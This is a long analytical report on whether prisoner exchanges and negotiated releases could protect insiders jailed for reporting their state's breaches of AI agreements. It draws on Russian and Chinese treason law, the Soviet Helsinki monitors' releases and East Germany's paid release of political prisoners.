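# Prisoner exchanges as a way out for insiders jailed for treason

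## Treason, pardons and how a prisoner exchange works

A prisoner exchange is a deal in which two or more governments free prisoners in return for the release of others. Many of those freed go home, such as a spy convicted by a foreign court or a journalist arrested while on assignment abroad. Others leave their country of citizenship, which had jailed them for treason, because a foreign government asked for them. An exchange is one form of negotiated release, a category that also includes releases in return for money, sanctions relief or goodwill.

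Some draft international agreements on AI rely in part on insiders, people whose work gives them authorised access to a state's or company's secrets, to report violations that inspectors would miss. This report uses "AI treaty reporter" for an insider who tells a foreign government or an international body that their own state is breaking such an agreement. Asylum, the obvious protection, works for a reporter who has already left the country but does not help one in prison, because the government offering it has no authority over the prison. By then, secrecy and any legal immunity that the agreement promised have also failed. A protection that still works at that stage is a backstop, and the main candidate is bargaining for the prisoner's release. No state is known to have jailed someone for reporting a breach of an AI agreement, so the evidence has to come from the releases of people jailed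 by their own state in comparable circumstances.

### What counts as treason

Treason is a crime against the state to which a person owes allegiance, usually their own. Espionage is the secret gathering or passing of protected information for a foreign power, and both citizens and foreigners can commit it. According to *Treason*, a chapter of country information from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), Russian law treats espionage by a Russian citizen as a form of treason under Article 275 of the Criminal Code, while Article 276 covers espionage by foreigners and stateless people. The label matters little for comparing cases, so "treason prisoner" here means anyone whose own state has jailed them for treason or for espionage against it.

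An official Russian summary of Article 275, *Условия наступления уголовной ответственности за государственную измену* ("Conditions of criminal liability for treason"), lists four forms of the crime: espionage, handing over state secrets, going over to the enemy, and giving a foreign state or organisation financial, material, advisory or other help in activity against Russia's security. The penalty is either life in prison or 12 to 20 years with a possible fine of up to 500,000 roubles.

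The clause on state secrets poses the main risk to an insider. It covers secrets that a person holds in trust or has learned through service, work or study, and the recipient may be a foreign state, a foreign organisation, an international organisation or a representative of any of these. An inspectorate under an AI agreement would presumably be an international organisation. A Russian engineer who sent it classified records of an undeclared training run would therefore fall within the article on its face, whether or not the records revealed a breach of Russia's own obligations. A defence lawyer could argue that reporting to a body Russia itself had joined is not treason, because the official summary describes treason in general as hostile activity against Russian security. Past cases suggest that this argument would have little chance of success. Ivan Pavlov, a Russian lawyer who specialises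 in treason cases, told EUAA that the last known acquittal was in 1999.

Much of this law is recent. *Федеральный закон от 14.07.2022 № 260-ФЗ* (2022), the copy of the law of 14 July 2022 in the Russian legal database КонсультантПлюс, shows a rewritten Article 275 that included going over to the enemy, which at that time meant taking part in forces directly opposing Russia. The same law created Article 275.1, on "confidential" cooperation with a representative of a foreign state or of an international or foreign organisation. That offence carries three to eight years and applies even if the citizen passes on no secrets, provided they set up and maintain the relationship in order to assist activity that they know to be directed against Russia's security. The law also set a penalty of up to three years for people with present or past access to state secrets who leave the country in knowing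 breach of a travel restriction. An insider could thus commit one crime by talking to an inspector, if a court judged the inspector's work to be directed against Russia's security, and another by leaving to seek asylum despite a travel restriction.

On 28 April 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed another law, which raised the maximum sentence for treason from 20 years to life, according to Interfax's *Putin signs bill on life imprisonment for treason, tougher punishment for sabotage*. The law also introduced a penalty for helping to enforce the decisions of foreign government agencies or of international organisations to which Russia does not belong. This could cover cooperation with an AI inspectorate that Russia had declined to join or had left. In December 2024 parliament widened the definition of "going over to the enemy" to include voluntary participation in the work of an enemy's authorities,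 institutions, enterprises or organisations, where that work is deliberately directed against Russia's security. According to Meduza's *Widening the net*, the security services might interpret "enemy" to include NATO countries that arm Ukraine.

The 2022 text exempts a person who has committed treason from liability only if they helped to prevent further damage to Russia's interests, through a voluntary and timely report to the authorities or in some other way, and committed no other crime in the process. For an AI treaty reporter, that would probably mean informing on the people who received their treaty report.

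Chinese law covers the same conduct in a different way. Article 111 of the Criminal Law, as translated in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), applies to anyone who steals, spies on, or illegally buys or provides state secrets or intelligence for an organisation, institution or individual overseas. The ordinary sentence is five to ten years, with up to five years for minor cases and ten years to life for especially serious ones. Espionage under Article 110, which includes joining an espionage organisation or accepting a mission from one, ordinarily carries ten years to life, or three to ten years where the circumstances are relatively minor. Article 113 permits the death penalty for most crimes in the chapter, including those under Articles 110 and 111, where the harm is extremely serious or the circumstances extremely grave. Article 109 makes defection by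 a state functionary a crime in itself, with a heavier sentence for those who hold state secrets, but it does not carry the death penalty.

Article 111 is broad because it covers "intelligence". The Supreme People's Court defined this in 2000 as items that involve the security and interests of the nation and are not public, or should not be. The definition is excerpted in *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used*, from the CECC, a US congressional commission on China. A missing secrecy stamp is no defence if the person knew, or should have known, that the item bore on national security. The electricity records of an undeclared data centre might well qualify as intelligence. The newer *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) also extends its definition of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents, data and materials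 related to national security.

### Who goes to prison for treason

People jailed under these articles differ widely. Some are agents, who secretly worked for a foreign intelligence service. In 2006 a court convicted Sergei Skripal, a colonel in Russian military intelligence, of spying for Britain's MI6 and sentenced him to 13 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Who Are the Spies Russia is Swapping?* (2010). The foreign service has a reason to want its agent back, if only because its other agents will notice how it treats one who is caught.

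Other prisoners disclosed true information about their state's breaches of its own law or promises, without taking orders from a foreign service. A person who reports their state's violation of an AI treaty belongs in this group. The nearest precedents are the Soviet citizens who, from 1976, documented their government's violations of the human rights clauses of the Helsinki accords.

People in the remaining group neither spied nor revealed anything secret. Courts have convicted them for work based on open sources, donations or speech. Igor Sutyagin, an arms researcher who always maintained his innocence, is the best-known person convicted for work based on open sources. EUAA cites a man sentenced to 13 years for giving 50 euros to the Ukrainian military and another sentenced to 15 years for sending 500 dollars to a Ukrainian foundation. Yevgeny Smirnov, a lawyer with the Russian legal aid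 group Department One, told Meduza that courts had used Article 275.1 against people who put up anti-war posters or sent news to Telegram bots, and against a journalist for working on a news story.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a prisoner was an agent or someone who disclosed a wrong. Prosecutors have every reason to present the second as the first, and the trial is usually closed. Russian courts convicted 284 people in treason and espionage cases in the first half of 2026, and about three-quarters of them remain anonymous, according to Department One's count in Memorial's *Number of 'high treason' and 'espionage' cases this year exceeds total* (2026). Anonymity matters for bargaining because a foreign government cannot ask for a prisoner it has never heard of.

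### From first contact to handover

No written doctrine guides prisoner exchanges, as The Indian Express (2024) noted after the large exchange between Russia and Western countries that August. They still follow a recognisable sequence, which tends to begin in a back channel, usually between intelligence services. These services have their own interest in the outcome and can talk while diplomats are not on speaking terms. Stanovaya (2024), in *Russia-West Prisoner Swap Does Not Herald a Detente*, implies that intelligence services play this role when she predicts that Russian and American intelligence would have less need to stay in close contact after the August exchange.

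The two sides then trade lists of names. A government will rarely give up someone valuable unless the other side can deliver a prisoner it wants back. In the 2024 talks, Russia wanted Vadim Krasikov, a Russian serving a life sentence in Germany for a murder in Berlin. ABC News' *An assassin, a Putin foe's death, secret talks* quotes Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, as saying that his side had come to see Krasikov as "a key". The United States did not hold Krasikov, so Germany had to join the deal. Stanovaya describes one-for-one as Russia's usual principle, which it abandoned on that occasion by freeing sixteen people for eight. ABA Journal recounts that earlier deals had come together and then collapsed, once because the central figure died in a Russian prison, and that American officials had at times tried to free several people and settled for one.

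Once the lists match, leaders have to approve them, and each state needs a lawful way to release its prisoners. In Russia the president's power of pardon is enough. A pardon by a head of state ends a sentence, while a commutation shortens it and leaves the conviction standing. Putin signed pardons for thirteen people on 1 August 2024. The stated aim, according to TASS's *Putin signs orders pardoning swapped prisoners*, was the return of Russian citizens held abroad, and it did not concern the merits of the convictions. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin confirms Putin pardoned 13 prisoners freed in wide ranging swap* (2024) noted that sixteen people had left, so a published pardon is evidently not always necessary.

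Germany had a harder legal problem because the court that convicted Krasikov had ruled out early release, as DW's *Vadim Krasikov* explains. It used Section 456a of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which lets prosecutors stop enforcing a sentence when the authorities deport or extradite the convict. Justice minister Marco Buschmann asked the Prosecutor General for the release on the Monday before the Thursday handover. He cited the risk to German foreign policy and security interests and the danger to the lives of the prisoners on the other side, according to the Bulgarian outlet Fakti. If an answer on the Law Stack Exchange forum page *What is the legal basis under US law for prisoner swaps* is right, the United States carried out its side of a 2010 exchange without any pardon, because the Russian defendants pleaded guilty, a judge sentenced them to time served, and the government deported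 them.

A prisoner may also have to sign an admission of guilt to be pardoned. Russian criminal law does not require one, a lawyer told Meduza in *Russia traded seven of its citizens for hackers, spies, and an assassin* (2024), but members of the president's own Human Rights Council have said that the security services often demand it anyway. An innocent donor who signs loses some dignity, but an AI treaty reporter may lose more, because the state can use the confession to discredit the original report.

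The transfer and handover are the last steps and happen quickly. Guards move the prisoners to an airport, sometimes before relatives know anything definite. In 2010, a day after a lawyer said Sutyagin had reportedly been flown to Vienna, his brother was still waiting for a phone call. The two groups may pass each other on the tarmac or, in the Cold War, on the Glienicke Bridge between West Berlin and Potsdam, as AP describes. A third country often hosts the exchange. Turkey did so in 2024 because it had good political relations with all the parties, according to *Major East-West prisoner exchange* (2024), an analysis by OSW, a Warsaw research institute.

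No one can compel a state to release its own citizen at any point in this sequence. The UN Charter is based on the sovereign equality of states, and one government has no jurisdiction over another's prisons. Consular rights allow a government to visit its nationals in jail abroad, and prisoner transfer treaties send convicts home to serve out their sentences, but neither helps a treason prisoner jailed in their own country. UN human rights bodies can find a detention arbitrary, but they have no means of ending it. The jailing state therefore has to want something else more than it wants to keep the prisoner, and part of what it would give up is the prisoner's value as a deterrent to others.

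### Four tests for a backstop

Whether such bargaining could serve as a backstop depends first on how likely a person in the reporter's position is to get out this way. Famous releases are a poor guide, because the people left behind attract less attention. Chatham House's *An illusion of mercy* (2024) put the number of political prisoners still in Russian jails after the August exchange at about 1,200.

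Speed is measured from arrest to handover, because the prisoner's time in custody starts at the arrest. According to Memorial's published count, the average sentence in the Russian cases of early 2026 was close to 16 years. Release after five years would spare a prisoner most of such a term, but it would come too late for someone in poor health, or for the reporter to testify about a violation while it was going on.

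A prisoner may be forced into exile as well as into a confession. Some of the Russians freed in 2024 said that they had not wanted release if it meant exile, according to Chatham House. They may legally return, but the lawyer whom Meduza consulted warned that the authorities could open new criminal cases at any time to keep them away. A new case now has consequences abroad as well. *Russia strips rights of citizens abroad in sweeping new 'traitor' law* (Aleksandrova, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Russian parliament passed a law that freezes the accounts, seizes the property and blocks the passport renewals of citizens abroad who are evading charges at home. Lawyers called the effect a "de facto loss of citizenship".

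The last test is whether a reporter could count on release in advance. Insiders decide whether to report while they are still free, so a rescue that nobody could have predicted gives them no reason to take the risk. A foreign government can promise beforehand to ask for the reporter by name and offer something in return, but it cannot promise that the government holding the reporter will agree.

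## Soviet treaty monitors freed by exchange, 1979 to 1986

The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 and printed the full text in its newspapers, including the human rights clauses. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov, with Lyudmila Alexeyeva and others, founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to record the government's violations of those clauses. Members signed reports on abuses and kept Western diplomats and journalists informed. The KGB, the Soviet security service, complained to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that these reports undermined the government's claim to be honouring the accord. Early in 1977 the party leadership resolved to "intercept and curtail the activities" of Orlov and several others, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Remembering Professor Yuri Orlov* (2020).

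The monitors are an imperfect match for an AI treaty reporter because they did not work from classified files and the Final Act was a political commitment, not a binding treaty. Still, their cases are the best evidence of how a government treats citizens who hold it to an international promise. CIA analysts noted that prosecutors at Orlov's trial accused him of sending slanderous information abroad but never mentioned that he led the group. When the Carter administration raised the arrest of another member, Alexander Ginzburg, the Politburo told its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, to answer that human rights were an internal matter.

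### Alexander Ginzburg, April 1979

The KGB arrested Ginzburg in February 1977. The charge was evidently anti-Soviet agitation, since a CIA review of May 1978 expected Orlov to face the same general offence as Ginzburg, and Orlov was charged with anti-Soviet agitation. Ginzburg spent a little over two years in custody, much less than Orlov or Anatoly Shcharansky, the third monitor whose release the United States negotiated. He was lucky in his timing, because the FBI had just caught two people whom the Soviet government wanted back.

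In May 1978 FBI agents arrested two Soviet UN officials, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, on a country road near Newark, New Jersey, and accused them of receiving classified material on anti-submarine warfare. Papers Past's *F.B.I. charges two Russian diplomats in 'classic spy case'*, a press report from the time, adds that a third suspect escaped arrest because he had diplomatic immunity. An American court convicted Enger and Chernyayev of espionage. The bargaining seems to have begun almost at once. A White House file labelled "Prisoner Exchanges" starts in the month of the arrests and includes Vance's *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, on his talks with the Soviet foreign minister that July.

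Dobrynin and Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, began serious talks in the autumn. Carter and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, gave final approval, according to a CBS broadcast of 28 April 1979 preserved by Past Daily. CBS linked the deal to SALT, the strategic nuclear arms treaty the two governments were then negotiating, and suggested that the exchange might win over some senators. Soviet records fit this chronology. The Bukovsky Archive's *Political releases* (2024) dates the Politburo's decision to mid-November 1978 and its approval of the final decrees to 24 April 1979.

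Three days later, Carter commuted the two agents' sentences and five Soviet prisoners arrived in the United States (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Exchange of Prisoners White House Statement*, 1979). Of the five, only Ginzburg had belonged to the Moscow group. Mark Dymshits and Edward Kuznetsov had joined a plot to hijack a plane and fly out of the country, Georgi Vins was a Baptist pastor, and Valentyn Moroz was a Ukrainian nationalist.

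Nobody asked the five prisoners whether they wanted to leave, and they did not know that preparations were under way. The decrees stripped them of citizenship and expelled them. The KGB later counted the expulsion as a success, describing the departures as a blow to plans to "unsettle socialism from within". It also expected the departure of five "Jewish nationalists", a separate group released at the same time, to improve conditions before the 1980 Moscow Olympics. A jailed critic who still attracts attention abroad may be a burden to the state as well as a deterrent to others, in which case exile harms the state less than it appears to.

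The agreement also provided that the prisoners' immediate families could leave "without obstacle or delay", but it did not define an immediate family. Soviet officials then obstructed the families' departure, as Brzezinski reported to Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. They seized Vins's wife outside an American office and held her for several hours. They also refused to recognise the power of attorney her husband had sent her, on the ground that he was no longer a Soviet citizen. They cut off the telephone of Ginzburg's wife, Arina, and refused to let the couple's informally adopted son leave before he had finished his military service. American protests solved most of these problems, but by the time Brzezinski wrote, the United States had handed over both agents and had little leverage left beyond protest.

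### Anatoly Shcharansky, February 1986

Shcharansky, who later took the name Natan Sharansky, was a computer specialist and a spokesman for the refuseniks, Soviet Jews whom the state would not let emigrate. He was the only one of the three monitors convicted of treason. The KGB arrested him in mid-March 1977. In April 1978 the KGB, the chief prosecutor and apparently the justice ministry proposed delaying the trials of Shcharansky, Orlov and Ginzburg until a politically suitable time. The summary in the Bukovsky Archive's *Putting Helsinki Group members & "spies" on trial* lists Shcharansky among the dissidents, separately from three men described as spies.

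By June the Soviet leadership had decided to present the case publicly as espionage. In Politburo minutes in the Bukovsky Archive's *Shcharansky's upcoming trial* (2018), members discussed how Dobrynin could tell the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, that the trial would be closed and that the court had plenty of material on Shcharansky's links with the CIA. In July the court sentenced him to 13 years.

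Newspapers were already speculating that month that he might leave in an exchange (Papers Past, *Shcharansky may be freed in spy-swap*), but he waited more than seven more years. CBS reported in April 1979 that talks about him were continuing. Before an exchange of agents in June 1985, American negotiators asked for him again, and also for the physicist Andrei Sakharov, but the Soviet side refused, a Justice Department official told the Los Angeles Times (1985).

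William Woessner, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee of American agencies that put together the eventual deal. In ADST's *A Crack in the Iron Curtain* (2016), a collection of diplomats' oral histories, he recalled that the main prisoners traded in return were Karl and Hana Koecher, a Czech couple arrested in the United States for spying. The Justice Department thought its case against them was weak and agreed within a day to let them go. Wolfgang Vogel, an East German lawyer, carried offers between the two sides. A few days after the committee agreed, the CIA asked to add more names, and Woessner said it was too late. A senior CIA official complained to Secretary of State George Shultz, who dismissed the complaint.

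Woessner gave this account 13 years later and placed the handover on a bright June day, though it took place in February, on a bridge dusted with snow. He also gives only one side of the agencies' quarrel. Accounts differ on how long the talks took. *Shcharansky Wins Freedom in Berlin in Prison Trade*, a 1986 press report, describes secret talks over the preceding months between officials in Washington, Bonn and East Berlin. John Martin, a former Justice Department lawyer who took part, told The Washington Times (2010) that this exchange and the one in June 1985 took more than two years of negotiation. Both may be right if the earlier talks led to the later ones.

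On 11 February 1986, after almost nine years in custody, Shcharansky walked across the Glienicke Bridge into West Berlin. He had learned only the day before that he was leaving. Three people held by Eastern governments as Western spies followed him, and five accused or convicted agents went the other way. At Frankfurt airport he received an Israeli passport. The Israeli embassy in Bonn told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he had been an Israeli citizen since January 1974, so he had a country to go to, unlike a prisoner whose only nationality is that of the jailing state.

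### Why American officials would not call him a spy

Shcharansky crossed about half an hour before the other eight. *Scharansky Is Released in Berlin*, another report from that day, says the Americans insisted on the gap. *One step across the white line and smiling Shcharansky is free* (Haeger, 1986) says they did so because officials rejected the Soviet claim that he had spied for the United States. They maintained that the KGB had jailed him for his work on human rights and Jewish emigration.

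The half-hour clearly protected his reputation, and it probably protected other people too. The Soviet evidence against him included his contacts with Robert Toth, an American newspaper correspondent, and a monitor could hardly work without such contacts. If the Americans had collected him together with their agents, Soviet prosecutors could have used the handover as proof against the next person who spoke to a reporter or an embassy. An AI treaty reporter would face the same danger, and so would colleagues who had stayed silent until then.

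The CIA normally refuses to comment on whether anyone works for it. Woessner, who thought that policy wise, said the agency went further in disclaiming Shcharansky than he had ever known it to go. The denial created a problem for the CIA, because once an intelligence service denies some prisoners, its silence about others starts to look like an admission that they worked for it. A denial also does little good unless it is true, so anyone receiving reports under an AI agreement has reason to keep well away from intelligence work.

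Later accounts only partly preserve the distinction. Most describe Shcharansky as a dissident, but the Allied Museum in Berlin catalogues a photograph of him with the American ambassadors under the title *Agentenaustausch auf der Glienicker Brücke* ("Exchange of agents on the Glienicke Bridge"), and RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, includes him in a list of Cold War exchanges as traded for Koecher and his wife.

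### Yuri Orlov, October 1986

The KGB arrested Orlov on 10 February 1977. On 18 May 1978 a court gave him the maximum sentence for anti-Soviet agitation, seven years in a labour camp followed by five of internal exile. He served the full camp term. The National Security Archive's *Background on Orlov Daniloff Zakharov* (1986), a White House staff memorandum, describes his exile in a Siberian village reachable only by air. He lived in a one-room shack without running water, and a beating had left one of his arms useless. Officials had told the villagers that he was a traitor and that they must not speak to him.

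His release grew out of two arrests unrelated to his case. In August 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet employee of the United Nations, as he allegedly tried to buy classified documents in New York. A week later the KGB seized Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist in Moscow, and accused him of espionage. Each government wanted its citizen back, but President Ronald Reagan did not want to be seen trading a reporter for a spy.

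According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record of talks that September, Shultz proposed that the Soviet side free Daniloff first and that the United States free Zakharov 24 hours later, when Orlov and four or five others would also go free. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted this sequence but would add only Orlov, whom he called a "gift". Shultz named two sick people, Ida Nudel and David Goldfarb, and also Matvey Finkel, whom the authorities would not let leave the country although his American wife, who lived in Moscow, was free to go. Shevardnadze said he would look at such cases later, outside this deal. He had instructions to hold Orlov for a month after the exchange but offered to cut the delay to ten or fifteen days.

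The instructions came from Mikhail Gorbachev. At a Politburo meeting on 22 September, he had considered an American list of 25 dissidents in prison or exile and agreed to free one. He told the meeting, "We also have our limits," and said the public would not understand if they went beyond Daniloff and Orlov in a single month.

Zakharov pleaded no contest on 30 September and left for home. Shultz announced Orlov's release the same morning, and minutes later Reagan announced that he would meet Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Orlov, who had spent nearly ten years in prison, camps and exile, reached New York with his wife on 5 October.

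It is debatable whether this was a prisoner exchange. The Los Angeles Times' *The Impasse Ends* reports that Daniloff rejected the description. Reagan denied any connection between Daniloff's release and Zakharov's, but in the same session with reporters, printed in Shultz and Reagan's *Statement by Secretary of State George P. Shultz* (1986), he said that the United States had several times traded convicted spies for dissidents. The National Security Archive concludes from the Soviet documents that Orlov's freedom was tied to the Reykjavik meeting and not to the exchange for Daniloff. Yet Shultz had told Shevardnadze that "it was all one package", including the meeting in Iceland. Most likely, Orlov's release let Reagan show he had gained something in return for Zakharov, and Gorbachev agreed to it because he wanted the meeting.

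Neither Orlov nor his wife had ever applied to emigrate. Soviet officials told Orlov only that he had lost his citizenship, his son told the Los Angeles Times (1986), and Orlov guessed the rest. He made a new career as a physicist at Cornell University and returned to Moscow in 1989 and 1990, each time on a visa. The Russian republic's supreme court eventually overturned his conviction, finding no intent to weaken the Soviet state.

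### How the other monitors fared

The Moscow group had 22 members and disbanded after the authorities had imprisoned or exiled most of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Physics Job, Jailed for Dissident Role*. Bargaining freed three of the members. Since "most" of 22 means at least 12, they were at most a quarter of those punished, and probably less.

At least one member died in custody. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Orlov Vows to Continue Rights Fight*, Orlov told reporters when he landed in New York that Anatoly Marchenko, another founder of the group, had been on hunger strike in prison since 4 August. Marchenko died that December. Alexeyeva had gone abroad early in 1977, soon after the first arrests. Most of those still in camps or exile in late 1986 had to wait while Gorbachev's government gradually released prisoners over the following months and years. The Soviet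 Union received no individual agents in return for these releases.

The odds of release by exchange look worse for Soviet political prisoners in general. Soon after the Helsinki signing, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov put their number at 860. The American deals of 1979 and 1986 together freed seven dissidents.

### What won a place on the list

Family pressure helped, at least for Shcharansky. His wife, Avital, whom he had not seen since the day after their wedding in 1974, campaigned for him throughout his imprisonment, and Woessner called her relentless. She gained access to very senior officials. The Ronald Reagan Library's *Dissidents (2/23)*, a White House file, lists a briefing paper for a meeting between her and the vice president.

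Shcharansky's fame did not get him out quickly. The State Department counted 27 representations to the Soviet government in human rights cases in the second half of 1979, some of them about his health, according to a list held by the National Security Archive. He stayed in prison for six more years. Orlov was freed even though he had become "a kind of forgotten man" beside Sakharov and Shcharansky, in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Human-Rights Hero* (1986). American officials had kept his name on their list, so it was available when they needed one.

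Members of Congress asked about individual prisoners. Raymond Smith, a diplomat at the Moscow embassy, recalled in the ADST collection that he spent Saturday afternoons among the refuseniks outside the synagogue partly so that he could answer those questions. The Senate also had to approve any arms treaty. Carter's press secretary, Jody Powell, advised him to explain to the Soviet side that his stand on human rights gave him more room at home to make progress on arms control. Soviet leaders therefore had a reason to release someone when a treaty was at stake.

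The dates suggest that campaigns and congressional letters determined who was on the list, and that the timing of releases depended on summits, treaties and the supply of captured agents. Ginzburg was freed as SALT neared completion, and Orlov days before the Reykjavik summit. The link is weaker for Shcharansky, although he was released about three months after the first Reagan–Gorbachev summit. None of the three could have foreseen this in 1976. Smith watched the authorities send some activists to Siberia and expel others to the West, and could find no pattern. He suspected that the authorities chose almost at random so that nobody would see dissent as a way to leave the country.

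Knowledge of secrets counted heavily against a prisoner, which is the most discouraging finding here for insiders. The Soviet government commonly refused to let refuseniks emigrate by claiming they knew state secrets, even when this was hard to believe. In Sakharov's case it was true, since he had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Orlov wrote in his memoirs that Reagan told him the United States had asked for Sakharov too, and that the Soviet side had called it impossible because he knew too much about nuclear weapons. Orlov advised Reagan to stop asking for Sakharov's emigration and to ask only that he be allowed to live freely inside the Soviet Union. By June 1989 Sakharov was a member of the new Soviet parliament.

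## Prisoners bought and exchanged out of East Germany

Political prisoners in East Germany had a steadier way out than the Soviet monitors, who had to wait for a summit or for an arrest in New York that made a trade possible. West Germany bought the freedom of some East German prisoners every year from 1963 to 1989. This practice, known in German as *Häftlingsfreikauf* (buying prisoners free), is probably the closest any government has come to running a standing system of negotiated release. A year-by-year table in *Der Freikauf politischer Häftlinge aus der DDR von 1962/63 bis 1990* (Wölbern 2008), taken from a biography of the lawyer Wolfgang Vogel, puts the total at 33,755 prisoners from 1964 onwards. Many had been jailed for trying to flee the country or helping others to flee, and some had spied for the West.

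### How the trade began

In the 1950s the Protestant church gave legal help to political prisoners in East Germany. The Berlin Wall made this much harder after August 1961, when the East German authorities barred the bishop of Berlin, Kurt Scharf, from entering. Scharf sent a church lawyer, Reymar von Wedel, to see Vogel in East Berlin. Koch, in *Die Rolle der Kirchen im deutsch-deutschen Häftlingsfreikauf*, uses both men's memories to date their first meeting to June 1962.

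Vogel was well placed to deal with both sides. Time's *An East-West Swap* credits him with helping to arrange the 1962 exchange of the American pilot Francis Gary Powers for the Soviet agent Rudolf Abel. He worked secretly for the Stasi, the East German security ministry, under the cover name "Georg". His contact, the Stasi officer Heinz Volpert, also handled the ministry's relations with the Western churches. But Vogel was also a practising Catholic with close ties to the bishops, and Koch notes that Scharf later vouched for him to the West German government.

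The churches' first purchase freed 15 people in exchange for three wagonloads of potash, according to *Freikauf politischer Häftlinge 1963-1989* (2003), Gedenkbibliothek's report of a talk by the historian Johannes Raschka. By 1963 the churches had bought out about a hundred people. The Bonn government made its first purchase that year, paying 200,000 Deutschmarks (DM) for eight prisoners, Jan Philipp Wölbern told a 2018 panel, whose proceedings were published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

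Negotiations in 1964 turned these ransoms into a system. Document summaries in the Bundesarchiv's *Dokumente zur Deutschlandpolitik* trace the bargaining almost week by week. In early May East Germany offered to release 50 prisoners for money and to exchange Count Hoensbroech, jailed in the East for helping people escape, for a man named Hofé, whom West Germany held on suspicion of espionage. Within a week the offer had grown to 500 prisoners. In July Bonn proposed goods worth DM 15 to 20 million, plus Hofé, for 650 people. East Germany countered with 750 for DM 30 million, then 800 for DM 34 million. On 27 July they settled on 800 prisoners for goods worth DM 32 million, or DM 40,000 per prisoner, and expected the first releases on 15 August.

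The West German government was unsure at first whether Vogel spoke for East Germany, since a rival East Berlin lawyer, Friedrich Karl Kaul, claimed the sole right to negotiate. Vogel announced a few releases in advance to prove his authority.

### Getting onto a list

West German officials had kept a card index of political prisoners since the 1950s. They filled it from newspaper reports, show trials and enquiries by relatives in the West, and by the early 1960s it held several thousand cases. Wölbern told the panel that when the purchases started, officials looked first for people who had already served many years or were old and frail.

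The index covered only part of the prison population, and officials could not work through all of it. A ministry note of April 1964 put the number of political prisoners at 13,000, according to the Bundesarchiv. The cabinet gave priority to 150 students jailed for helping people escape. Ludwig Rehlinger, the official who ran the purchases, reported that his list of these students was complete, while many other files remained unexamined. The file of a prisoner without friends in the West to press the case could easily be overlooked. Goethe-Institut's *Negotiations in the shadows* describes how relatives and friends hired lawyers to get a name onto the lists. The churches could also propose names, but Bonn made the final decision.

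Jürgen Stange, a West Berlin lawyer, took the lists to Vogel. From 1965 to 1976 he did so formally on behalf of the two main churches, because West Germany did not recognise East Germany as a state in 1965 and wanted to stay in the background. East German officials accepted some names on each list and refused others. The two sides could argue for months about the refusals, and a higher payment sometimes settled the matter.

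Prisoners knew little about these deals. Sigrid Grünewald, a West Berliner jailed in 1982 for trying to smuggle out her East German fiancé, was eating breakfast when a guard told her to pack. Guards drove her to the prison in Karl-Marx-Stadt, now Chemnitz, from which released prisoners left for the West. A prosecutor there told her she was leaving for good behaviour. She said to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung panel that she had to stop herself from asking how much he was getting for her.

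The Stasi exploited the prisoners' hopes of release. In the early 1980s inmates began tattooing themselves with American flags or swastikas, which embarrassed the authorities. The Stasi sent some of them to Karl-Marx-Stadt as if for release, though nobody had ever planned to free them. It pretended to discover the tattoos at the final medical examination and sent the men back. Word soon spread that a tattoo ruled out release, as the Stasi had intended.

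At least in the early years, being bought out did not always mean leaving East Germany. Bonn soon secured the prisoners' right to choose where they would live. Of about 4,800 people bought out by the end of the 1960s, nearly 2,100 stayed in East Germany, according to Wölbern. It is unclear how freely they chose. East Germany had refused in 1964 to let everyone go west, and Wölbern suspects that officials pressured prisoners to stay.

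### What a prisoner cost

The negotiators priced the first eight prisoners one by one, at an average of DM 25,000 each. A flat rate of DM 40,000 followed in 1964, but the two sides still argued over individual cases. East Germany might demand DM 80,000 for a spy who had served only a quarter of a sentence, and Bonn refused to pay the full rate for someone with a month left to serve. In 1982, a special round of purchases for particularly difficult cases cost an average of DM 200,000 per prisoner.

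Accounts differ on the flat rate introduced in 1977. The transcript of Wölbern's talk gives DM 66,000. The Gedenkbibliothek report gives DM 96,000 and adds that the price could be much higher depending on the prisoner's sentence, time left to serve and education. The DM 96,000 figure is more likely, because a federal foundation quoted by the Goethe-Institut puts the later price at about DM 90,000.

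West Germany paid mostly in goods. A 1957 agreement already let the Protestant church ship raw materials to East Germany and have their value credited to the churches there. The prisoner trade was modelled on this arrangement and named *Kirchengeschäft B* ("church business B"). Staff of the church's welfare agency in Stuttgart ordered the goods, which included machinery and fruit. Koch writes that a sceptical senior official in Bonn found the purchases much easier to approve once the church handled the deliveries.

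The West German government wanted the deliveries to benefit ordinary East Germans rather than their government. But much of the value ended up in an account at a bank in East Berlin, and the East German government used it to pay for imports from the West.

The payments in the table total DM 3,436.8 million, or about DM 101,800 for each of the 33,755 prisoners. This average overstates the price per prisoner because the payments also covered 215,019 people who left to join their families. The figures for 1964 give a better estimate because there were no family departures that year. West Germany paid DM 37.9 million for 884 prisoners, or about DM 42,900 each, which is close to the agreed rate.

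### Who was hard to buy

LAkD's *Politische Haft* (2024) cites a rough estimate of 200,000 political prisoners over East Germany's whole existence. By that estimate, the purchases would have freed about one in six. This figure understates a prisoner's chances after 1963, because the estimate includes everyone jailed in the harsh years before the trade began.

People convicted of trying to leave East Germany tended to get out soonest. Grünewald's fiancé, sentenced to about two years, left after ten months. The writer Constanze Neumann's parents, who had tried to escape with her, spent a year and a half in prison.

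Prisoners convicted of espionage could wait longer for release. Manfred Matthies, a West Berlin student who had helped more than 80 people escape, was sentenced in 1973 to 13 years for people-smuggling, espionage and terrorism. His interrogator told him not to worry, since he might spend another year in prison before Bonn paid for him. At Bautzen II, the special prison where many convicted spies were held, he met men serving life who had already served 12 and 14 years. He gave up hope of an early release and was surprised when it came after three years and nine months.

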